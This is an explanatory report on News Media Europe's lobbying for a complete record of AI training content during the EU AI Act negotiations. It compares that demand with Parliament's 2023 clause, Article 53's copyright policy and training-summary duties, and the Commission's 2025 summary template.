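# News Media Europe's lobbying on the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI provisions, 2023–2024

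## News Media Europe and the copyright question before the AI Act negotiators

News Media Europe (NME) is a Brussels trade association that represents news publishers before the EU institutions. In 2023, during the AI Act negotiations, NME and three other press organisations asked the negotiators to make developers of generative AI record everything they train their systems on. These systems learn from very large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright and some of it journalism. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training content, rather than the complete record the press organisations had requested. It is hard to tell whether their lobbying led even to the summary requirement, because other groups were asking for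 transparency in the same months and the negotiators met in private.

### A breakaway association

Publishers' associations from eleven countries, including the United Kingdom, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden, left the European Newspaper Publishers' Association (ENPA) and launched NME in January 2016. The new body represented more than 2,100 titles, and copyright was on its agenda from the start. News Media Europe (2016) announced that the launch followed a meeting between the association's copyright task force, chaired by a senior lawyer at Guardian Media Group, and Günther Oettinger, then the European commissioner for the digital economy.

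By March 2024 NME was describing itself, in the *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), as representing over 2,700 news brands in print, online, radio and television "through national associations from sixteen countries". A newspaper is therefore usually connected to NME through its national association. For a Finnish daily, this is Uutismedian liitto, the Finnish media association, whose chairman, Juha Laakkonen, now also heads NME, according to News Media Europe's *Presidency* page. Chief executives of national associations sit on NME's board alongside individual publishers, and News Media Europe's *Our Values* presents this arrangement as crucial to its lobbying.

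Wout van Wijk became head of News Media Europe's secretariat on 1 July 2016 and was still its director in June 2026, so he held the post throughout the AI Act talks. According to News Media Europe's announcement at the time, he had previously been senior EU public affairs manager at the technology company Huawei.

NME is a small operation. Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their finances and staff in the EU Transparency Register, where NME has the number 577812220311-81. LobbyFacts' *News Media Europe* page, which republishes the register's data, gives lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999 for 2023 and three full-time lobbyists, all with passes to the Parliament. It also lists 22 meetings with the upper levels of the Commission since 2016, many of them about media freedom or copyright. The only one in 2023 was on 27 November, when NME met two members of the cabinet of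 Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president for values and transparency, to discuss "Artificial Intelligence Act, media". That was less than two weeks before the political deal on the Act, so NME had access at a late and important moment, but the entry gives only the subject of the meeting, not what was said. The list leaves out meetings with junior Commission staff, and with the members of Parliament and national governments who vote on the law.

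Three other bodies have similar names or similar members. The European Magazine Media Association (EMMA) says it represents 15,000 publishing houses with 50,000 magazine titles. ENPA, the association that NME's founders left, still represents sixteen national newspaper associations in thirteen countries. The European Publishers Council (EPC), which has lobbied since 1991, is instead a group of chairmen and chief executives of large media groups. LobbyFacts' *European Publishers Council (EPC)* page puts its declared costs for 2019 at €400,000 to €499,999, more than NME declared for 2023.

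The four organisations are easy to confuse because they often act together. All of them signed the March 2024 statement, and in March 2026 EMMA, ENPA and News Media Europe were still issuing joint press releases as separate organisations. But confusing them makes influence harder to trace, because a demand from "European publishers" in general, or from the EPC in particular, is not evidence of what NME wanted.

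### One newspaper site under the mining exception

The publishers' grievance starts from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), the Copyright Directive, which predates the boom in generative AI. Among other things, the directive deals with text and data mining, the use of software to analyse digital text and data for patterns, trends and correlations. Mining often involves copying, and copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. The directive contains two exceptions for mining. Article 3 applies to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. Article 4, the European Union's *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, is open to anybody and, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones.

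A daily newspaper might put half its articles online for free and keep the other half for subscribers. If an AI company copies them with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies their contents, the exception in Article 4 covers only works to which the company has lawful access. The free articles qualify because the directive counts material that a publisher has made available to the public online. The subscribers' articles may qualify if the company has paid for a subscription, but not if the crawler bypasses the paywall. Where access is lawful, the company may copy the articles, extract data from them and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Article 4 does not require it to pay the newspaper.

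Under Article 4(3), a newspaper can opt out of the exception by expressly reserving its rights "in an appropriate manner", which for content on the open web calls for machine-readable means. Recital 18, in the directive's preamble, mentions metadata (labels that software can read) and a website's terms and conditions. Including terms and conditions is a little odd, since they are written for human readers. Once the newspaper has opted out, the AI company needs a licence, which the newspaper can sell or refuse. A university mining the same site for research does not need one, because the opt-out does not affect the research exception in Article 3.

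The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023), considered the directive's definition of text and data mining broad enough to cover much of what training a generative model involves, but still ranked whether training counts as mining among the biggest questions in EU copyright law. Publishers also had complaints about the opt-out itself. The law firm Freshfields, in *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), listed those it was hearing from the creative industries: nobody was sure how to opt out, opt-outs were hard to enforce, developers could get round them by taking the same material from another database, and the system offered no fair remuneration.

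The newspaper would struggle to enforce its opt-out. If it opts out in March and an AI company trains a new model in June, the newspaper knows what instructions it has given crawlers, and it may find the company's crawler in its server records. But it cannot see whether its articles were used to train the model, or whether they came from a collection that someone else had compiled, perhaps before March. The model's answers do not settle this either, because a model that can summarise a news event may have been trained on other outlets' reports of it. Without access to the training data, the newspaper cannot tell whether the company respected the opt-out, and it has little evidence to take to court.

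Quintais saw this as a clear shortcoming of the whole approach, which in practice depends on datasets being public. Opting out of a public dataset can work on a large scale. The image generator Stable Diffusion used an open dataset from the German non-profit LAION, and a tool called HaveIBeenTrained let artists search for their pictures and ask for their removal. The company behind the tool said more than a billion artworks had been withdrawn from the training set by late April 2023. Newspapers have no such tool for searching closed datasets.

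Rightsholders were not alone in calling for transparency. Authors' and performers' groups did so, but so did Communia, which defends the opt-out as a fair balance between rightsholders and AI developers. It recommended a general transparency requirement so that creators could make an informed choice about whether to opt out. Commentators also disagreed about who would benefit from the opt-out if it worked, though what developers disclose matters on either view. Paul Keller argued that a working opt-out would give rightsholders bargaining power and lead to paid licences. Trendacosta and Doctorow expected dominant media companies to make artists sign away their training rights for little money, leaving the market more concentrated.

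The Commission had meanwhile said, in an answer that Freshfields quotes, that it was not planning to revise the Copyright Directive, so the AI Act was the obvious bill to amend for anyone who wanted a disclosure duty soon.

### Three positions and a closed room

An EU law of this kind starts with a Commission proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on an identical text. They usually do so through trilogues, which The Parliament Magazine describes as closed-door, informal negotiations between the three institutions. Trilogues are routine, although the EU treaties do not mention them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 such meetings in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024.

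The Parliament and the Council each negotiate under a mandate. The Parliament's team consists of the rapporteur (the member in charge of the file), a committee chair or vice-chair who presides, and shadow rapporteurs from the other political groups that want to take part. The Council's presidency negotiates for the governments. The negotiators revise a working paper with four columns, three for the institutions' positions and a fourth for compromise wording. Staff deal with the more technical points in separate meetings and leave the contested ones to the politicians. When the fourth column is complete, the provisional deal goes back to the Council and the Parliament for approval. Members of Parliament can still table amendments at that stage, but adopting any would reopen the negotiation with the Council, so the deal usually stands.

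The Parliament's team has to report back to its committee after each meeting, but Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the negotiations. Del Monte cites an EU court ruling that criticised the absence of detailed and uniform minutes. Claims about NME's influence are therefore hard to verify. One can compare a letter with the final law, but the reasons a particular phrase entered the fourth column were mostly not made public.

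The AI Act's legislative process lasted almost three years. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and Freshfields notes that it did not cover copyright. The Council of the EU (2022) announced its common position on 6 December 2022. According to Quintais, generative AI had disrupted the Parliament's work on the bill by spring 2023 and forced lawmakers to rethink who should bear which duties. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary, and sent the bill to trilogue negotiations.

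The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* dates it to 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks, while Radel-Cormann (2024), in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, gives 9 December. The deal then looked uncertain for some weeks. France led the objections, fearing that Europe would fall behind in developing the technology, and Germany also argued for loosening some requirements. The ambassadors of the 27 member states nevertheless approved the text on 2 February 2024. Briganti (2024), in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, reported that the vote was unanimous but had been far from certain. A source told Agence Europe that the text had undergone few last-minute changes. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament,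 *Artificial Intelligence Act*, press release).

### Article 28b(4)(c)

The copyright clause that went into the trilogues came from the European Parliament, which adopted its text in June 2023. The clause was part of a new Article 28b on foundation models, the usual term at the time for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Article 28b(4) applied to companies that provided foundation models for generative AI or adapted them for that use. Point (c) required these companies to document their use of copyrighted training data and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of it.

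The short clause gives no template and does not define sufficient detail. It does not mention opt-outs, although Quintais read it as the provision most clearly aimed at making them usable. Freshfields put the maximum fine for a provider that broke the rules at €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

Quintais published his criticism shortly before the committee vote scheduled for 11 May 2023, working from a leaked draft in which the clause had a different number and did not yet contain the words "sufficiently detailed". He argued that no provider could comply if the aim was an itemised list of copyrighted works and their owners. Copyright in the EU arises without registration, so there is no register to consult. The threshold of originality is low, so a vast number of ordinary texts and pictures are protected. Ownership can differ between countries, and ownership data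 are poor. He also objected that lawmakers had added the duty at the last minute without assessing its impact. He thought rightsholders needed enough access to datasets to exercise their opt-outs, and suggested that the clause instead require providers to make good-faith or best efforts to document how they deal with copyrighted material.

The two added words left the problem unsolved. Freshfields, reviewing the later wording, still found it hard to say what a sufficiently detailed summary was or how often a provider would have to update it. It expected some providers to disclose too much and others too little, and it asked how the duty would fit with their interest in keeping trade secrets. It also saw why rightsholders might like the clause, because on one reading they could use the summary to find their works in a dataset and then demand removal or compensation.

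Quintais's argument is strongest against a list of individual works. A newspaper could manage with less detail. If a provider disclosed the web domains from which it had collected text, the newspaper could look for its own address, and nobody would have to decide which articles were original enough for protection or who owned each photograph. The Parliament's wording made this solution awkward because it attached the duty to copyrighted data, so the provider had to work out what was copyrighted before it could summarise anything. NME and its co-signatories asked for a record of all training content, which would avoid the sorting but require a much larger disclosure and conflict more sharply with trade secrets.

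## The 2023 letter asking for a complete record of training content

The demand for a complete record comes from a short letter to the AI Act negotiators, *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation* (2023). Three people signed it for four organisations: Wout van Wijk for NME, Ilias Konteas for both EMMA and ENPA, and Renate Schroeder for the European Federation of Journalists (EFJ), which represents journalists rather than publishers. The letter doesn't indicate who wrote the first draft, so it is evidence that NME shared the position but not that NME originated it.

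The letter is undated. BVPA, a German association of picture agencies, put a copy on its website in October 2023. The signatories refer to Article 28b(4)(c) as Parliament's proposal, so they probably wrote after Parliament adopted its text in June. A more exact date would help in judging the letter's influence. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* lists the first four political trilogues as 14 June, 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October 2023. The negotiators still had most of their work ahead of them in July, but only the December round remained by the last week of October.

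### From a summary to an automatic log

The signatories thought Parliament's clause justified but badly worded. It required a summary of copyrighted training data, and they objected that a summary would not show rightsholders clearly whether anyone was exploiting their content. For example, an AI company might truthfully report that it had trained a model on "news websites in twenty European languages", and a Danish newspaper would still not know whether its own articles had been used.

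They proposed instead that providers of generative AI be required to keep a "complete, comprehensive and up-to-date record" of everything they used, whether for training, for "input" or for some other purpose. Later in the letter, they suggested that AI systems should "automatically record" all content and data fed into them. This goes well beyond Parliament's clause, which covered only copyrighted works used for training.

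The signatories nevertheless described their own proposal as feasible and Parliament's as burdensome and impractical. This had some basis, because a crawler needs the address of every page it fetches and could save the address and date without the sorting that Parliament's clause required. But the signatories did not describe a technical method, estimate the cost or name a developer that already kept such a log. After the political deal in December, EMMA and ENPA again said that full transparency was feasible, and referred to "good technical solutions" without naming any.

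The signatories wrote that transparency was not about changing copyright rules, but that without it rightsholders could not tell whether AI developers had respected their opt-outs. This is the strongest part of their case, because a dated log would show whether a developer copied a newspaper's articles before or after the opt-out. The log would still depend on the developer's honesty, and the signatories did not propose that anyone audit it.

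NME saw problems with using opt-outs as well as checking them. In a blog post of 26 April 2023, *World IP Day 2023*, it reported that publishers had been reluctant to opt out because they feared losing visibility in search engines. It suggested more granular opt-outs, which would let a newspaper keep its articles out of AI training while readers could still find them online. A record of training content would not solve this problem, because a newspaper that is afraid to opt out has no opt-out to check. The newspaper could still use the record as evidence when negotiating a licence.

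NME also doubted that the mining exception suited generative AI. It argued in the same post that the technology goes further than text and data mining because it produces new output, and that nobody had envisaged a tool like ChatGPT when the EU negotiated the directive. By February 2024 it was calling for mining to require publishers' prior consent, in its *Principles of responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2024). The letter's assurance about copyright rules accurately describes the record it requested, but NME did want those rules to change.

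Finally, the signatories argued that the record would improve quality control and protect democratic debate from disinformation and bias, since people could verify the content behind an AI system's output. NME had worried in its April post that AI systems would learn from less reliable material if publishers opted out. A record could expose a developer that relied on propaganda sites, but it could not show that a particular answer was true, because a model trained on accurate articles can still produce false statements. NME itself had described generative AI's output as a prediction of the most probable answer.

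The signatories did not ask for AI companies to have or disclose a policy for complying with copyright law. The final Act contains a duty of this kind, and the idea was already circulating by 23 October 2023, when Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) welcomed a proposal to make developers disclose such policies. NME may have supported the idea elsewhere, but the letter does not show that it did.

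### Access, trade secrets and the word "input"

It is unclear who could have read the record. The signatories wanted to build on Parliament's clause, which required providers to publish their summaries, but their own wording only requires providers to "keep" a record. They also wanted creators to be able to verify whether a developer had used their content. Providers could meet both requirements by publishing the whole record, by answering a newspaper that asked about its own web address, or by showing the record to a regulator, who would check it on the newspaper's behalf.

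These options differ greatly in what they would reveal to competitors. A public list of every source would let a rival reconstruct a collection that a developer had spent years assembling and cleaning, while a yes-or-no answer about one newspaper's website would reveal much less. The signatories did not mention trade secrets. After the Act passed, NME called the protection of trade secrets a loophole that "swallows the rule" in *European Commission's AI transparency template facilitates theft by AI companies*, its response to the Commission's form for the Act's training summaries. The other three organisations may not have held that view in 2023.

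The letter also does not define "input". The signatories listed it separately from training, so they presumably meant something else by it. They may have meant live retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web and uses the articles it finds to answer a user's question. A developer can use an article this way without training a model on it, so a record limited to training would omit this use.

NME had a commercial interest in live retrieval. In April 2023 it had warned that AI summaries in search engines would reduce traffic to publishers' websites. In its February 2024 principles, it asked for payment both for training and for "surfacing specific information in response to user queries", and for developers to disclose the specific purposes for which they used content. The letter's argument about verifying the content behind an output also makes more sense if the record covers retrieval,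 because a training log cannot show which articles a chatbot retrieved for a particular answer.

Live retrieval is therefore the most likely meaning, but taken literally, "all content and data" fed into a system would also include whatever users type or upload, such as a patient's hospital letter. The signatories are very unlikely to have wanted publishers to search through that. A negotiator who adopted their proposal would have had to define the term.

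### The technology companies' objections

Technology companies were resisting copyright amendments before the letter appeared. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology firms, published *Europe's AI Act Risks Being Derailed by Last-minute Copyright Debate* on its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. CCIA argued that rightsholders could already prohibit mining or sell licences for it, and that the EU should enforce its existing rules instead of adding new ones. The post is undated, but it mentions Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a decision from late the previous month, which puts it in about April 2023. CCIA was therefore replying to earlier demands from publishers.

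CCIA repeated the argument on 27 November 2023, this time with five other associations, in a statement published as DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). DOT Europe represents large internet companies, and another signatory, BSA, represents software companies. The associations considered EU copyright law already comprehensive and said the mining exception and its opt-out could deal with AI. They thought further copyright duties did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and complained that nobody had assessed the impact of such late additions.

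The press organisations' best reply is that the opt-out is of little use if nobody can check whether developers respect it. The associations offered the opt-out as a remedy but did not explain how a publisher would discover that a developer had ignored it. The press organisations had the better argument on this point, but it shows only that publishers need some information about training data, not that they need a complete record.

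DOT Europe (2023) had made a more practical objection a month earlier, in an open letter of 23 October. It called disclosure duties impossible to meet, because developers collect data from the web continuously and would have to disclose too much of it. The press organisations could answer that constant change is a reason to automate the record, and that keeping a log is easier than publishing one. But DOT Europe was objecting to disclosure, and the press organisations could not say how much disclosure they were asking for because they had not decided who would see the record.

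Copyright was a minor issue in the talks by then. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November, the day of the associations' statement, had ended without progress on foundation models. France, Italy and Germany wanted a code of conduct for these models instead of rules in the Act, with no European sanctions at first. If they had prevailed, the Act might have had no binding article to which negotiators could add a requirement for a complete record of training content, or even a summary.

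### Publishers against a copyright clause

Some publishers opposed the amendments too. The European Independent Media Publishers (EIMP), an association representing more than 1,000 mostly small and digital outlets, urged lawmakers not to "regulate AI and copyright hastily". It regarded the AI Act as product safety law and therefore the wrong place for copyright. It would consider reviewing copyright rules only after an impact assessment and a public consultation. Its statement is undated, but EIMP wrote that the negotiations were entering their final phase, which suggests the autumn of 2023.

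EIMP supported its complaint by stating that neither the Commission's proposal nor the positions of the Council and the Parliament had contained "such provisions". If this means any provision on copyright, it is wrong about the Parliament, whose June position included Article 28b(4)(c). Radel-Cormann also notes that this position called for transparency about copyright-protected content. EIMP may have meant only newer proposals, such as the duty to have a copyright policy, which was not in Parliament's clause. But it did not make that distinction, and a reader would conclude that copyright had first appeared during the trilogues.

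The remaining objection, that lawmakers should assess the impact first, is harder to dismiss. The press organisations could reply that a record changes nobody's right to copy or to refuse permission, so the EU could introduce it without reopening copyright law. They could also use their argument about disinformation to connect the record with the purposes of the Act. Neither reply addresses the burden on providers of generative AI, who would all have a new duty to log everything automatically. The signatories claimed this burden would be proportionate but gave no figures.

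### Proportionate transparency

Communia and Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, wanted more transparency but rejected a complete list of training content. They issued their statement on 23 October 2023, the day before a trilogue. Introducing the text in *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), Communia welcomed practical measures that would show whether developers were respecting opt-outs.

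Despite this disagreement, the two organisations agreed with the press organisations that transparency should cover training data in general, not only copyrighted works.

Creative Commons and Communia disagreed with the letter about how much detail was necessary. They argued that developers should not have to "literally list out every item", because this was impractical and unnecessary for making opt-outs work. They wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, and warned that a heavy burden would leave AI development to a few large firms. They also wanted an independent body, such as the planned AI Office, to work out the details.

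Whether opt-outs require an itemised record depends on where developers get a publisher's articles. If a developer took them from the publisher's own website, a list of web domains would be enough to alert the publisher. If it took them from a pirate site or another company's dataset, the publisher might not recognise the source, and only a more detailed record would reveal the copying. This gives the press organisations a real argument for asking for more than a list of domains. Their answer to concerns about small developers was weaker, because they asked every provider for the same record and relied on automation to keep the burden low.

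### What else NME did between June and December

Many other organisations made similar demands. An August 2023 letter from media organisations, reported by the British trade magazine InPublishing, called for the disclosure of training sets. The signatories InPublishing lists include the European Publishers Council but not NME. In October, EBU's *AI Act* (2023) set out the priorities of public broadcasters. They could not tell whether AI developers were using their content, and they considered Parliament's clause a step in the right direction. Germany's private broadcasters agreed but wanted the clause to be more precise, according to VAUNET's *Position zum AI-Act-E und dem laufenden Trilog* (2023).

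On 23 November, fifteen organisations of creative workers called for "strong record-keeping", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. The EFJ was one of them, but the text in its *Transparency must be put back at the heart of the AI Act* does not list NME as a signatory. Negotiators could therefore have heard the demand for record-keeping from several groups that autumn.

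Publishers also had a set of global AI principles from September 2023, which the World Association of News Publishers supported. NME said in a footnote to its own February 2024 principles that the global ones had inspired it. The footnote connects NME to an international campaign by publishers, but does not show which of NME's demands came from that campaign.

Apart from the press letter, no NME paper or press quotation on the AI Act is known from June to December 2023. NME's archive contains five press releases from those months, one about Google's advertising business and four about the European Media Freedom Act, a separate law on media independence. NME's next known text on the AI Act is a blog post of 5 February 2024, *Beyond the AI Act*. However, the archive is not a full account of NME's lobbying. It omits the press letter and the meeting with Věra Jourová's cabinet on 27 November,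 the day the six technology associations published their objections.

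## What Article 53 requires and how far it matches the letter

RightsTech's *AI Transparency Report*, written shortly after the trilogue of 24 October 2023, described an apparent agreement to regulate foundation models in tiers. Basic transparency rules would apply to all foundation models, and "very capable" ones would face additional requirements. Developers would have to respect opt-outs and disclose something about the contents of their training data. The negotiators were still discussing how much detail to require, so the press organisations' request for a complete record concerned an open question. The negotiators hoped to finish on 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*.

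France, Germany and Italy then put the arrangement in doubt. In a joint paper of 18 November, reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks came from how AI was used rather than from the technology itself. Under their code of conduct, developers would publish technical data sheets with information about the model, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Penalties would follow only after repeated breaches. Agence Europe's description of the data sheets does not mention training content. Three days before the paper, Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had suggested that moving the rules from the Act into later implementing measures might unblock the talks, although he did not want this.

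The December deal kept binding rules in the Act but left the contents of the training summary to a template from the AI Office. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include* (2023) analysed a draft of the compromise that POLITICO had published. Creative Commons thought a provider might comply simply by stating that it used web data from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It also welcomed the fact that the summary now had to cover all training data, not only copyrighted works.

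### The copyright policy and the training summary

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* places both copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The copyright policy duty, Article 53(1)(c), requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The article does not require them to publish the policy or show it to a newspaper.

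Recital 105, in the preamble to the text the European Parliament approved in March 2024, applies the Copyright Directive's opt-out rule to providers of general-purpose AI models. In a 2025 journal article expanded from his 2023 Kluwer Copyright Blog post, João Pedro Quintais reads the Act as confirming that training a generative model involves text and data mining, but he considers it an open question whether mining covers all the copying involved. The Act gives publishers more reason to use their opt-outs but weakens NME's argument that generative AI had gone beyond what the mining exception covers.

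The copyright policy duty reaches beyond the EU. Under *Recital 106*, as published by the European Commission, a provider that sells a model in the EU must meet this duty wherever it did the copying for training. Otherwise a company could gain an advantage by training in a country with lower copyright standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that this passage explicitly mentions only the copyright policy. The summary duty depends less on a recital for its reach, because it applies to models on the EU market and covers the content used to train them, wherever the provider collected it.

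Quintais notes that the Act does not cover organisations that compile datasets but do not provide models, such as LAION. In September 2024 a Hamburg court treated LAION as a research organisation and found that the exception for text and data mining for scientific research covered its copying. Newspapers cannot opt out of that exception, so a research body may lawfully copy their articles into a dataset that AI companies later use. The companies need their own legal basis for training on the dataset, but a newspaper may find it hard to discover that they have used it.

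Under Article 53(1)(d), providers must also tell the public what they trained a model on, in a "sufficiently detailed summary". According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107*, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets, and it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, a provider could list its main datasets and describe its other sources in a narrative.

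These aims conflict. A newspaper that wants to enforce its copyright needs to know whether its own articles were used for training, and a narrative about "other data sources" will rarely include that information. Under *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a policy and has published a summary, but does not check the training data work by work. Copyright enforcement is separate and usually goes through the courts.

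The AI Office and national authorities can also request technical documentation about a model and its training, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a different set of documents. Article 53 gives newspapers no right to either set. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risks, but all providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

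### Four differences

The table compares the summary duty with its predecessor and with the proposal in *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation*.

| | Parliament's clause (June 2023) | The press letter (2023) | Article 53(1)(d) (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Copyrighted training data | All content and data used for training, "input" or any other purpose | All content used for training |
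| Detail | Sufficiently detailed summary | Complete, automatic and up-to-date record | Sufficiently detailed summary, following a template |
| Who sees it | The public | Not specified | The public |
| Can a newspaper find its articles? | Depends on the detail of the summary | Yes, if it has access to the record | Not individual articles, but possibly its web domain |

Article 53 matches the letter most closely on which content it covers. Providers do not have to separate copyrighted works from other material, which was the most awkward part of Parliament's clause. But Article 53(1)(d) mentions only training, so it leaves out whatever the signatories meant by "input". It also keeps the summary, which the signatories had said would not show rightsholders whether anyone was using their content.

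In one respect, the law may be more useful than what the letter asked for. Anyone can read a published summary, but a newspaper could not use a complete record kept by a provider without a right to consult it.

### How much a summary can leave out

A French task force proposed an interpretation that would restore some of the missing detail. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, argued that the word "summary" limited what providers had to disclose about their techniques, not about their content. They compared the content to a list of ingredients, which could be public, and the techniques to a recipe, which could stay secret. For material collected online, they wanted providers to disclose web addresses and collection dates. This would have given newspapers much of what the press organisations had requested, at least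 for training.

The task force had a good argument based on the purpose of the duty, since rightsholders cannot easily enforce rights in works they cannot find. The wording of recital 107 is less favourable, because its example is a list of the *main* data collections, which would be a strange example if providers had to list every page.

The European Commission took the narrower view in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. It had received more than 430 responses to a consultation in 2024, and 111 stakeholders later commented on its approach. The Commission states that requiring details of individual works would go beyond what the Act means by a summary. It also excludes from the summary any material that a model retrieves while answering users, unless the model learns from it. The Commission acknowledges that such material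 may significantly influence a model's answers, but leaves its disclosure voluntary.

The required detail depends on where the provider got the data:

- For content that it scraped from the web, a provider must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The provider must also name its crawlers, describe their behaviour and give the period of collection.
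- For free public datasets, including copies of Common Crawl, it must name each large dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. It does not have to list the websites inside.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it need only state that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or other types of content.
- For other private datasets, it must name the main ones if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough.

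The 10% threshold does not appear in Article 53 or recital 107. The Commission chose it as a compromise between disclosure and trade secrets, and could have required a complete list of domains without requiring the addresses of individual articles. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether, to apply the threshold, providers should rank domains separately for text, images and other types of content or all together.

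In the template, providers must also explain how they respected opt-outs, which connects the summary with the copyright policy. A code of practice from July 2025 covers the details of that policy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must use the template but can choose whether to sign the code. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes the code as an aid to understanding compliance in practice. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to respect paywalls, follow instructions in robots.txt (a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid) and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. These commitments are useful to newspapers, but none requires a log of training content. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

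### A regional newspaper and the 10% rule

Suppose a small regional newspaper has 20,000 free articles on its website, averaging 400 words each. That is 8 million words, or roughly 50 megabytes of plain text. A large AI company scrapes text from 2 million domains, including the newspaper's, to train a model. The company must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text scraped, which is 200,000 domains. If the newspaper ranks 150,000th, it appears on the list. That rank is plausible because a broad crawl includes many websites with only a few pages.

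The same newspaper could easily be missing from another company's list. A company that scrapes only 30,000 domains, most of them large publishers, must list 3,000, so a newspaper ranked 12,000th would not appear. Small AI companies must list only 5% of the domains they scrape, up to a limit of 1,000, which they reach at 20,000 domains. A small company that scraped the original 2 million domains could therefore list 1,000 instead of 100,000. The ranking also depends on how a company measures content. If it used total file size across text and video, a site with a few long videos could outrank the newspaper's whole archive.

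If the newspaper appears in the summary, it learns that the company scraped its site and used at least some of the content for training. It also learns the crawler's name and the months in which the company collected its data, but not which articles the company took or how many. Suppose the newspaper opted out in March and the company gives its collection period as January to June. The newspaper can't tell from the summary whether the company copied the articles lawfully in February or ignored the opt-out in May. A dated log of the kind the press organisations wanted would show when the company copied them.

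If the newspaper isn't listed, it learns very little. The company may never have scraped its site, may have scraped it but ranked it too low to be listed, or may have obtained the articles through Common Crawl or a private dataset. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask about unlisted domains, but providers can refuse. The Commission also refers rightsholders to existing remedies under EU law, such as the right to information in intellectual property cases.

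In practice, the newspaper may have no summary or identifiable dataset in which to look for its name. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five documents resembling the required summary in January 2026, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August there were 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most named datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, so a newspaper would not know which copy to search.

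The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a later count of 80 summaries found and 46 models without one. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues' scoring method treats optional fields as mandatory, so these grades are not findings of illegality. The missing domain names are more serious, because the template requires them from any provider that trained on content it scraped.

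### When the duties apply

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. The AI Office could not enforce either duty until 2 August 2026, so for a year providers of new models had to comply but faced no fine under the Act.

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission's updated text of Article 53 shows no amendment to either copyright duty.

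The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and both figures exceed those in Parliament's version. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. A fine could therefore follow, but the office will judge whether the summary meets the template, not whether the provider infringed a particular newspaper's copyright.

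### Did the letter influence the law?

The planned summary duty predates the press organisations' letter. Quintais was already criticising it on 9 May 2023, and the signatories wrote in response to Parliament's clause. The phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" comes from that clause and survived into the Act despite their objections, so Article 53 does not appear to be a weakened version of a request for a complete record.

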